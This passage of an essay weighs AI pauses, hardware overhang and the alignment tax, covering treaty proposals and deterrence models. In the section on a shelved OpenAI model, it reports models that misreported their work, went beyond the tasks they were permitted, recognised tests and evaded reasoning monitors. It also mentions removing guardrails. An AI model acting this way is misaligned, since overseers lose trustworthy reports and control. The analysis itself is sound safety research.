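The most direct risk is that the improvements carry over to the unsafe method and matter more there. Suppose that, in the two-method model, systems become able to cause a catastrophe at 2 × 10²⁷. Before the research, nobody could build such a system, because even the unsafe method reached only 10²⁷. Afterward, the unsafe method reaches 3 × 10²⁷, so anyone willing to use it can pass the threshold, while the safer method reaches only 1.5 × 10²⁷. The research has increased the danger even though it has narrowed the gap between the two methods.

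Competition makes this kind of spillover more likely. Developers need no persuasion to adopt a safety technique that also improves their products, so techniques that add capability spread most easily. People still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm in this way. Government funding for safety research could have a similar problem, since companies have an incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety research and officials may struggle to tell the difference.

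The safer method might also stop improving, perhaps because people have to approve its important decisions and can approve only so many in a day, or because some valuable tasks require the kind of agency that the method rules out. In the two-method model, suppose the safer method hits a ceiling at a capability of 10²⁶. The research has raised the unsafe method's potential capability to 3 × 10²⁷, so the remaining jump is thirtyfold, three times as large as it would have been without the research, and it keeps growing as hardware improves. Users whose work needs more than the safer method can offer now face a tax of 100%, and many will switch. This may happen after years in which the safer method did well and governments saw no need to regulate the unsafe one.

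Finally, someone can remove the safety component and keep the capability. This is easiest when the component is separate from the rest of the system, as a monitor or guardrail is. If the 50% tax in the model consists of a guardrail that uses as much compute as the agent it checks, anyone who switches the guardrail off gets the twofold jump immediately, without a training run or new chips. This might be someone who has stolen the system, or a manager who needs to stay within a budget.

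Scientist AI has a version of this problem even without a separate guardrail. Somebody could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carries out that action. The agent would have the use of Scientist AI's full knowledge of the world. Bengio's team can restrict who has access and which questions the system answers, but another person can remove those restrictions too. A method is more robust to this if its safety and capability come from the same part of training, so that nobody can remove one without damaging the other.

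### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up some capability for the sake of safety by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. In some tests, the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

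Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with anything regarding safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". According to Mint, the trade-off in this case came from OpenAI's progress on "model laziness", in which a model puts in less effort when a task becomes difficult. Customers want a model to keep trying when it meets an obstacle, but a more persistent model may also look for a way around limits that somebody set deliberately. The alignment tax here was the useful persistence that OpenAI would have to give up to get a model that respects limits.

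The restraint lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and described it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. By then the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks while generating less text, so customers did not have to accept a weaker or more expensive product.

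The safety results were mixed. thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That worry seems reasonable for a model that more often recognises a test. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1, which may have been considerably worse than either model.

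The episode is good evidence that a leading company will cancel a planned product when its own tests go badly, even in a close race, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a lasting disadvantage. OpenAI lost only a few weeks, and it adjusted its existing method until it was satisfied with the result instead of switching to a safer one.

OpenAI also held capability back more selectively. When it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. Most customers could then use the rest of the model without delay. This approach gives up less than shelving a whole model, but the abilities still exist, and the public's safety depends on OpenAI's controls over who can use them.

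### If safety lets systems climb higher

The two-method model assumes that it is good to have a safer system at a higher level of capability. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that this may be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber four feet up who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will get much higher, but she will still fall, and a fall from there could kill her. A friend who knows all this shouldn't give her the chalk.

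Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a serious failure will happen at some point, and suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They also assume that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this to safety in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't lead to more dangerous ones. They offer the argument as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

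An obvious objection to improving safer methods is that it would raise the capability in use 150-fold, from 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. If the damage from a failure grows in proportion, and failure was certain at the lower level, the research has to cut the chance of failure at the higher level to 1 in 150 just to keep the expected damage the same.

Optimists reply that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of a failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is less than 20%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could keep improving like this. Every safety measure ultimately relies on people, regulators or physical switches, and none of these is perfectly reliable. They also think preventing harm requires a precision that causing it does not. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it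 adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse with a very powerful system could cause a disaster. These are good reasons not to expect perfect safety, but they make failure certain only if AI keeps getting more powerful indefinitely, and people might stop its progress.

A more serious difficulty is that AI developers may carry on after a small failure, so that the large one follows anyway, whereas a climber who breaks an ankle at four feet goes home. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that it would be absurd to let the village burn so that the first attack is a small one. They reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and an early one might prompt people to protect themselves. But in answering people who hope to learn from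 failures, they argue that institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI. If they are right, an early failure does less good, and there is less reason to allow one.

The argument also leaves out other developers. If one developer withholds safety measures and its system fails early, another may still scale the unsafe method to 10²⁷. We then learn little from the first failure about how powerful AI will become. Withholding safety measures works better if visible misbehaviour slows every developer down. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because tests revealed its faults, which gives some support to that idea. If the company's safety training had removed the signs of deception but not the tendency to deceive, OpenAI would probably have started selling the model in October.

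The argument is therefore strongest against measures that make a system look safe enough to sell, and much weaker against measures that also limit the harm when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues grant something close to this. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, and they accept that climbing with handles might be a good idea. They also list hardware restrictions among the policies that could follow from their argument. These could limit how powerful a system gets before its first failure, regardless of how well the safety measures work.

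## The case for restraint that limits hardware as well as training

Some critics of steady scaling think it would not prevent a sudden jump in capabilities even if every developer followed it. They would rather hold dangerous systems back for years. Many of them want governments to control chips as well as training runs, to avoid the jump that Belrose expects when a badly designed pause ends.

### Why a world with no idle chips could still see a jump

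Yudkowsky and Soares call it suicidal to race ahead in order to avoid an overhang. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they argue that intelligence probably has threshold effects, where a modest improvement suddenly makes far more possible. Human intelligence evolved in many small steps from something like a chimpanzee's, but this happened so quickly by evolutionary standards that other animals had no time to adapt to what people could then do. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was even faster. Increasing compute in small steps therefore doesn't guarantee that capabilities will grow gradually.

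Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI designs to become much more efficient. Suppose the smartest AI needs a large fraction of the world's computing power to run, as people who worry about overhang would like. It may be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand systems smarter than any human, each thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for improvement because a person runs on about 100 watts, while a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as ten million human bodies. Steady scaling uses up idle chips, but a leap in algorithmic efficiency immediately creates a new overhang. Steady scaling also leaves an overhang of chips for running trained models, since a developer who always trains at the limit has the most chips free for copies when training ends.

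Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that encountering increasingly smart AIs as early as possible would teach people to control them. Developers grow an AI through training instead of designing its parts, and nobody knows how to grow one that robustly cares about what its designers want. Growing more of them sooner doesn't solve that problem. Some of the research also has to happen in sequence because each result depends on the last, so a larger budget can't make up for having fewer years.

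Christiano had answered the comparison with chimpanzees in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the fact that a few changes made their human relatives good at both tells us little about how suddenly AI will improve. AI developers do select for useful abilities, and they would sell a system halfway between a chimpanzee and a person, so we should expect them to build such systems first. This is a good reply for abilities that developers measure and customers pay for, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody tests for or that a system has reason to hide.

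A defender of steady scaling can also question how quickly more efficient designs would arrive. Companies already spend heavily on efficiency, so an AI that can help would be joining a search that is well under way. It would need chips to test its ideas, but in this scenario it is already using much of the world's supply. The human brain proves that a far more efficient design is physically possible, but not that anyone would find it within months. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that the search would be quick, but a developer who scales on the assumption that it would be slow is taking a risk, because no one has shown that either.

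Freed hardware is also a problem for delay, because chips get cheaper in the meantime. This is a strong objection to a pause that doesn't limit chip factories, but a much weaker one to a pause that does.

### A new paradigm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms to understand future AI, doubts that scaling today's methods will lead to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he predicts that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Researchers would develop this algorithm through small experiments and publish much of what they found. He guesses that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch.

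If Byrnes is right, the overhang is already large, and developers can't close it by training bigger language models. Each data centre they build enlarges it, because whoever finds the new algorithm can use that data centre too.

Byrnes's view is also a problem for people who want to limit hardware. No government could easily keep chips from tens of thousands of groups if each needed only a few. He isn't sure that current efforts to delay AGI help, because he thinks the research that matters happens on toy models. A rule covering this research would have to restrict what scientists may investigate or publish, which is much harder to enforce than a limit on giant data centres.

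One objection is that today's methods may keep working. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning would stall, and that developers got past each barrier they named within a couple of years. If today's methods do keep working, scaling might produce AIs that discover the new paradigm themselves, and capable older systems could help examine it. But if the last stretch takes only a few person-years, there may be no time to use that help.

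### Halting training without storing up a jump

In the five-year example, governments froze the size of training runs while the stock of chips grew 32-fold. If they had also slowed chip production so that the stock doubled every two and a half years, it would have grown only fourfold. A freeze on chips would have left no training overhang from hardware.

Governments could instead lift the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size every six months, developers would take two and a half years to close the 32-fold gap, and people could examine the systems at each step. Developers who obeyed the rule would never make a large jump, but one who secretly ignored it could still use 32 times as much compute at once.

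Governments could also raise the limit on training compute only after systems at the current level pass safety tests. But if those systems fail, the limit stays in place while factories keep making chips, so the gap between available and permitted compute grows fastest when the systems are most worrying. Making chip production depend on the same tests would solve this, because nobody could build more hardware until the existing systems had passed.

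Meanwhile, companies could use the accumulated compute to test models, study how they work and run AIs that check other AIs. That should make the eventual restart safer, but the overhang would remain because companies could quickly switch the chips back to training, as they could under Larsen and Dean's proposal. To reduce what a cheat could do, governments have to limit the chips or be able to disable them.

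### A treaty with no planned restart

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed a very strict version of this restraint in November 2025. Their report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

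The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a registered facility, where inspectors could check its use. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just below the limit would therefore be of little use for a forbidden training run, unless someone found a much more efficient algorithm. For that reason, the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. This ban would cover some of what worries Byrnes, although research is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

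The treaty would let factories keep making chips, but inspectors would track new ones from the factory to a registered facility. The training overhang could therefore keep growing, although companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could no longer use them for large training runs. The MIRI team doesn't set a date for lifting the restrictions, which would last until development could proceed without the dangers. This avoids a scheduled jump, but the treaty could still collapse, and its members could then race with whatever hardware they had. The team accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

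### Plan A

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in disaster. In July 2026, the group published *AI 2040*, or Plan A, a scenario about what it would like governments to do instead. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries make their agreement in 2029, then take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones, most of which are in data centres too big to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's group expects them to find 98.5% of the existing chips. All these chips go into licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can visit. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly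 improve AI.

In the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a common ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. Around 2035, development pauses once AIs match top human experts. These systems stay in secure, guarded data centres, where people and other AIs monitor their work. They spend the following years on alignment research. In 2040, development restarts if people are confident that the systems are aligned. If people aren't confident, the pause can continue until they are.

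The plan includes a restart date out of concern that AI development could go too slowly as well as too fast. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, with the last one expiring in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. As chips and algorithms improve, small groups may also become able to train dangerous systems on hardware that nobody can track. The plan is therefore designed to get the benefit of the agreement within a decade or so.

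Plan A limits compute only loosely. According to one of its supplements, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. The stock grows roughly 10,000-fold in the 2030s.

Kokotajlo warns in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement broke down, the countries would resume the race with one or two orders of magnitude more compute than they would have had without it, and everything would happen even faster. He wants to make the growth in compute reversible, so that a failed agreement returns everyone roughly to where they started. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how this might work. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's data centres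 without bombing its rival's territory. Each country could also hold switches that disable the other's chips.

Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He defends it because he expects every alternative to be worse.

### Whether Plan A stores up too much hardware

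Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wood. According to the post, Kokotajlo's group estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the plan broke down in 2033, with 100 times the compute of 2030, the explosion would be 25 times as fast. If it broke down in 2040, after another 100-fold increase in compute, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so one that would originally have taken a year could take less than a day.

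These figures depend heavily on how well researchers can turn extra compute into progress. If tenfold compute made research only about three times as fast, the speed-up would be 10-fold in 2033 and 100-fold in 2040. At the 2040 rate, a year of progress would still take less than four days, so even under this more cautious assumption the plan doesn't work if the agreement fails late.

Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, but governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could immediately adopt all the forbidden ones. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to try. How much these two factors could add to the danger depends on how dangerous the original race was. As the post points out, making an intelligence explosion 100 times faster adds little risk if it was already 99% likely to cause extinction. If the risk was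 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the extra hardware could increase it substantially.

Plan A's safeguard is the threat to destroy data centres, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation if it attacks. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from destroying a cheating rival's data centres, because the rival would destroy the government's in return. The government might also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots to stop it from quickly rebuilding. By then, most of the physical economy would depend on those factories and robots. A president who hesitated for a few days might act too late.

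The post suggests pausing hardware first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, while capabilities rose slowly through better software. If this turned out badly, governments could still decide to build more chips. Removing existing hardware would be much harder, because nobody wants to demolish valuable data centres.

But letting hardware grow also has safety advantages. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read, while those with less may need smaller models that reason in strings of numbers no person can follow. Software is also easier to steal than chips, so if the legal projects stopped growing, a secret project with a fixed number of hidden chips could use stolen software to become a serious rival. The post leans towards pausing hardware first without claiming to know which approach is safer. The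 argument that governments could change course later seems good, provided they can protect the software in the meantime.

### How long a pause can deter cheating

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how growing compute affects an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but this learning slows as the gap narrows. If only the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six. Gan calls this period the catch-up time.

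During a mutual pause, neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and catches up in less time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Under these assumptions, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

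The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. In the main example, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for an honest pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets 1.0.

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would find a secret programme, per month, and w the time available. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so a country has no reason to cheat if

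3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring reduces the value of a pause to each country by 27m, and a country will join only if an honest pause is still worth at least as much as a race, so m can be at most (2.5 − 1.0)/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the available time, w, is at least 0.383/0.056, which is 6.89 months when calculated from the unrounded values.

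| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring | Worth joining? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

In the example, voluntary cooperation stops working at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. The game stops applying then, because a cheating follower no longer has time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't cooperate even at the start.

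They could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, which makes an honest pause more valuable and extends cooperation to month 25.5. A two-month delay between discovering the cheating and restarting brings the limit forward to month 10.9, and so does compute doubling every three months instead of six.

Even in the months when cooperation works, the monitoring is far from reliable. It only has to make cheating unattractive on average, and in the example, catching 32% of attempts in time is enough. Governments that wanted to prevent a breakout, rather than just deter it, would have to pay for much more monitoring.

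Gan derives the decline in catch-up time from a model of research, but most of the inputs are assumptions. He chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute, the length of the pause and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and the initial catch-up time are judgements by Kokotajlo's group. The model gives good reason to expect deterrence to get harder as hardware accumulates, but month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

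The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, but after the scheduled restart the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Cheating is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance if a country could use it to disable its rival.

When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from his simulation of the takeoff period, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume the race, so its threat to respond by racing isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1. It stops being possible at month 10.4.

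In Gan's example, compute grows about ninefold by month 18.9. At the middle of Plan A's range for 2034–2040, the same growth would take nearly five years, about as long as the planned pause. Slower chip production could therefore give the agreement much more time, if everything else in the example stayed the same.

But Plan A also encourages other countries to catch up with the leader, and in the model, cooperation is harder between equals. If a country needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to win, cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4. If it needs only six months' worth, no agreement can start. These results still assume Gan's fast growth in compute, as well as a pause at the beginning of the takeoff period. Plan A's pause comes at the end, when AIs can do far more of the research for a country that decides to cheat.

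## Does progress catch up after a halt?

The 32-fold jump at the end of the five-year ban happens only if developers who have trained nothing larger for five years can make good use of 32 times the compute almost at once. In that case, the ban postpones several years of progress, which then arrives quickly once the ban ends. Otherwise, the delay is followed by only a small jump.

### Two models of a two-year halt

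Zach Stein-Perlman compares two deliberately simple models in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In the catch-up model, once developers can train freely again, capabilities return to the curve they would have followed without the halt. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from the point where it stopped, so all later progress is delayed by the length of the halt. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two and doesn't claim to know where.

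Suppose governments forbid larger training runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, and catching up afterward takes one year. The table shows capability in years of ordinary progress since the halt began.

| Start of year | No halt | Catch-up | Old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2032 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In the catch-up model, developers make three years' worth of progress during 2029. In the other model, they make only the usual one year's worth, so AI stays permanently two years behind where it would have been without the halt.

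If a halt lasts H years and developers make up a share f of the lost progress over the next T years, they progress at 1 + fH/T times the usual rate during those T years. After a two-year halt, making up all the lost progress in one year requires three times the usual rate. Making up half of it in one year, or all of it in two, requires twice the usual rate. A forecast that progress will catch up is therefore not very informative unless it includes a timeframe.

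Whether progress catches up also matters to a company that halts alone. Suppose it is a year ahead of its rival and stops for two years. If it then resumes at its old rate, it will be a year behind. If it catches up to where it would have been without the halt, it will soon regain its lead. The more ground it can recover, the less of its lead it loses. Opponents of such a pause often object both that it gives up the lead and that it leads to a sudden jump in capabilities later, but these objections can't both be fully right.

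According to Stein-Perlman, a halt leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly, because governments reverse it or somebody evades it, and progress can largely catch up. He considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a rival country's success might frighten a government into repealing it. Evasion depends partly on how high the limit is, since inspectors can find a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than one of 10²⁰.

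### What developers lose by standing still

The catch-up model leaves out what developers learn by building things. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, although he doesn't know how much better. The developer might learn from the smaller run, for instance, which parts of the software break when ten times as many chips have to work together. A developer that skips it will first encounter those faults in the larger, more expensive run.

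Progress also makes further progress easier. A better model brings in revenue and attracts investment for the next one. A company with a leading model can hire and keep researchers more easily. Its users produce data on how people talk to a chatbot, and its researchers may work faster with the model's help. A halt interrupts all of this, so developers in 2029 would have less money, fewer experienced people and worse tools than if they had never stopped.

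Frightening capabilities could slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI, and a halt would postpone that reaction. But Stein-Perlman thinks the feedbacks speed up progress on balance, which makes full catch-up less realistic.

How much a halt interrupts depends on what it stops. If governments stop only the release of new models, developers can keep training and learning from it. If governments stop only larger training runs, companies can still sell their existing models, improve the products around them and collect data from users. That would preserve much of the revenue and some of the staff, though investors pay for expected growth as well as current sales. The feedbacks therefore give more reason to doubt that progress would catch up after a general ban on AI research than after a cap on the largest runs.

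### Heninger's search for a precedent

Stein-Perlman doubted that history offered a great analogue. Jeffrey Heninger, who also wrote for AI Impacts, looked for one. He wanted technologies that depend heavily on some input, as AI depends on chips and vehicles depend on engines. Something external, such as a war or a regulation, had to stop the technology's progress while the input kept improving. The better input then had to make progress faster than before the halt, bringing the technology back toward its old trend.

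Heninger reviewed 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track cost and production over time. He looked at several hundred graphs and also considered technologies that governments banned and later allowed again.

His closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years and stalled again just short of the old trend line.

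Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with a clear pause and then a full return to the trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three separate changes at once. Particle accelerators also slowed down as each design approached its limits and sped up with the next design. Heninger excluded both because neither shows what happens when somebody stops work on a technology that engineers could otherwise have improved.

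The prohibition of alcohol in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is more like a ban on AI. American industry improved a great deal in those years and other countries went on making alcohol, so producers could have come back with much better methods. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

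He also considered nuclear plants, which were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power think lighter rules could make plants ten times cheaper to build. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and predict a millionfold fall in cost.

Heninger knew of no good example of overhang in another technology. He still thinks it is a plausible danger for AI, but considers it more likely that progress would resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines followed when the halt ended. A ban also persuades investors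 and students that a technology won't be the next major one, and investors may return sooner than talented people do. Finally, an input such as computer chips may improve more slowly when a ban removes one of its main customers.

This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. A graph can count against catch-up only if it shows an outside interruption during which the input kept improving, and Heninger doesn't say how many do. The land speed record is one that does, and it partly caught up. His point about governments is a reason to doubt that a halt would end suddenly, but not that developers could catch up if it did.

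The land speed record gives some support to the earlier objection from an AI Impacts reader that AI differs because compute gets cheaper whether or not AI research continues. Jet engines improved during the pause in car racing because air forces wanted them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. Heninger points out that AI companies are a much larger part of the market for GPUs, and the whole market for TPUs, chips Google designed for AI. A halt that removed their demand would slow progress in these chips, whereas the racing pause did not slow progress in jet engines.

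Another reader proposed the naval treaty that limited battleships between the world wars. Aircraft improved throughout that period, and by the reader's count the US Navy went from seven large aircraft carriers at the start of World War II to more than 30 by its end. Heninger found the data on naval tonnage too unreliable to use. He also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and another participant added that the United States wouldn't have built so many carriers without the war. That makes the navy a poor test of how technologies normally develop, but it may still be relevant to an AI treaty, which could collapse in a similar crisis when governments are suddenly willing to spend far more.

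### Whether the inputs keep growing

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* centers on the claim that a halt would weaken the inputs to AI progress. The essay divides these inputs into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. The infrastructure includes software for large training runs and enough very capable people working together in one place. A halt would reduce demand for nearly all of these inputs, so chipmakers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the remaining steps also have to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to complete them after the halt as they would have without it.

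The essay was written in August 2023, when AI chips were scarce, and argues that the shortage is strong evidence against a sharp jump. Its author explained in the comments that chipmakers had been cautious about expanding even during a boom, and might be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted fewer chips.

One reader drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose training stops for three years and Nvidia releases three new generations of chips in that time, each four times as good as the last. A given budget then buys 4³ = 64 times as much compute. The reader expected algorithms to improve at least as fast, which gives another factor of 64, and assumed the largest developers would be willing to spend twice as much each year, which gives a factor of eight. The product is 32,768.

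The rates for chips and algorithms look much too high. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites estimates that training performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year.

| Growth over three years | Reader's estimate | At the rates Barnett cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
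| Compute per dollar | 64 | 2.2 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Spending | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | 32,768 | about 475 |

Even a 475-fold jump is too high an estimate for the day the halt ends. If small-scale research continued, existing systems would already be using the better algorithms, as in the five-year example. The jump would then come only from compute per dollar and spending, which together give about an 18-fold increase. Most of that increase comes from assuming that developers could multiply their spending by eight at once. The essay's author objected to that assumption in particular, and asked whether companies would keep raising their planned spending through a pause that might last ten years.

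An 18-fold jump would still be large, and the reader's other points are stronger than the arithmetic. People would still buy chips for video games and for running existing models. Other commenters added that chipmakers' existing commitments would keep research going for several years, and that students would avoid the field only if they expected a long halt. One commenter thought that a cap on the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because almost everything else would continue. Newer companies could also catch up with the leaders during the cap, so more developers would be ready to race when it ended.

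The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on how much the halt covers. The essay is persuasive about a long halt to all AI development, which would set back most of the inputs, but less so about a short cap on the largest training runs. Sevilla found that demand for running models was growing faster than capacity, which suggests that chipmakers in 2026 would still have had plenty of customers under such a cap.

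### Research that a cap leaves running

Researchers also need compute to develop better algorithms, so a cap that stopped this work would leave less to catch up with. Barnett, who works at MIRI, the institute behind the treaty with no planned restart, tested this with 36 innovations that developers had used in the initial training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original research paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

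Barnett kept these two quantities separate because some research needs much of one and little of the other. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. ZeRO, a method for dividing a large model's training among many chips, needed hardware more than 500 times as powerful, but so few operations that he counted them as negligible. A quarter of the innovations needed this few operations. Researchers could test them without training a whole model, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

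Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. One cap limited experiments to the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Another limited the hardware to eight Nvidia H100 chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either cap. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

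If anything, this method exaggerates the effect of a cap, because it treats an innovation as lost whenever the original experiments exceeded the limit. Researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier or run their hardware for longer. But Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, and many of the original papers didn't include the later work of checking that a method still works in large models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may need more compute for the innovations they keep secret. Barnett also didn't study improvements to the later stages of training, which have since become much more important.

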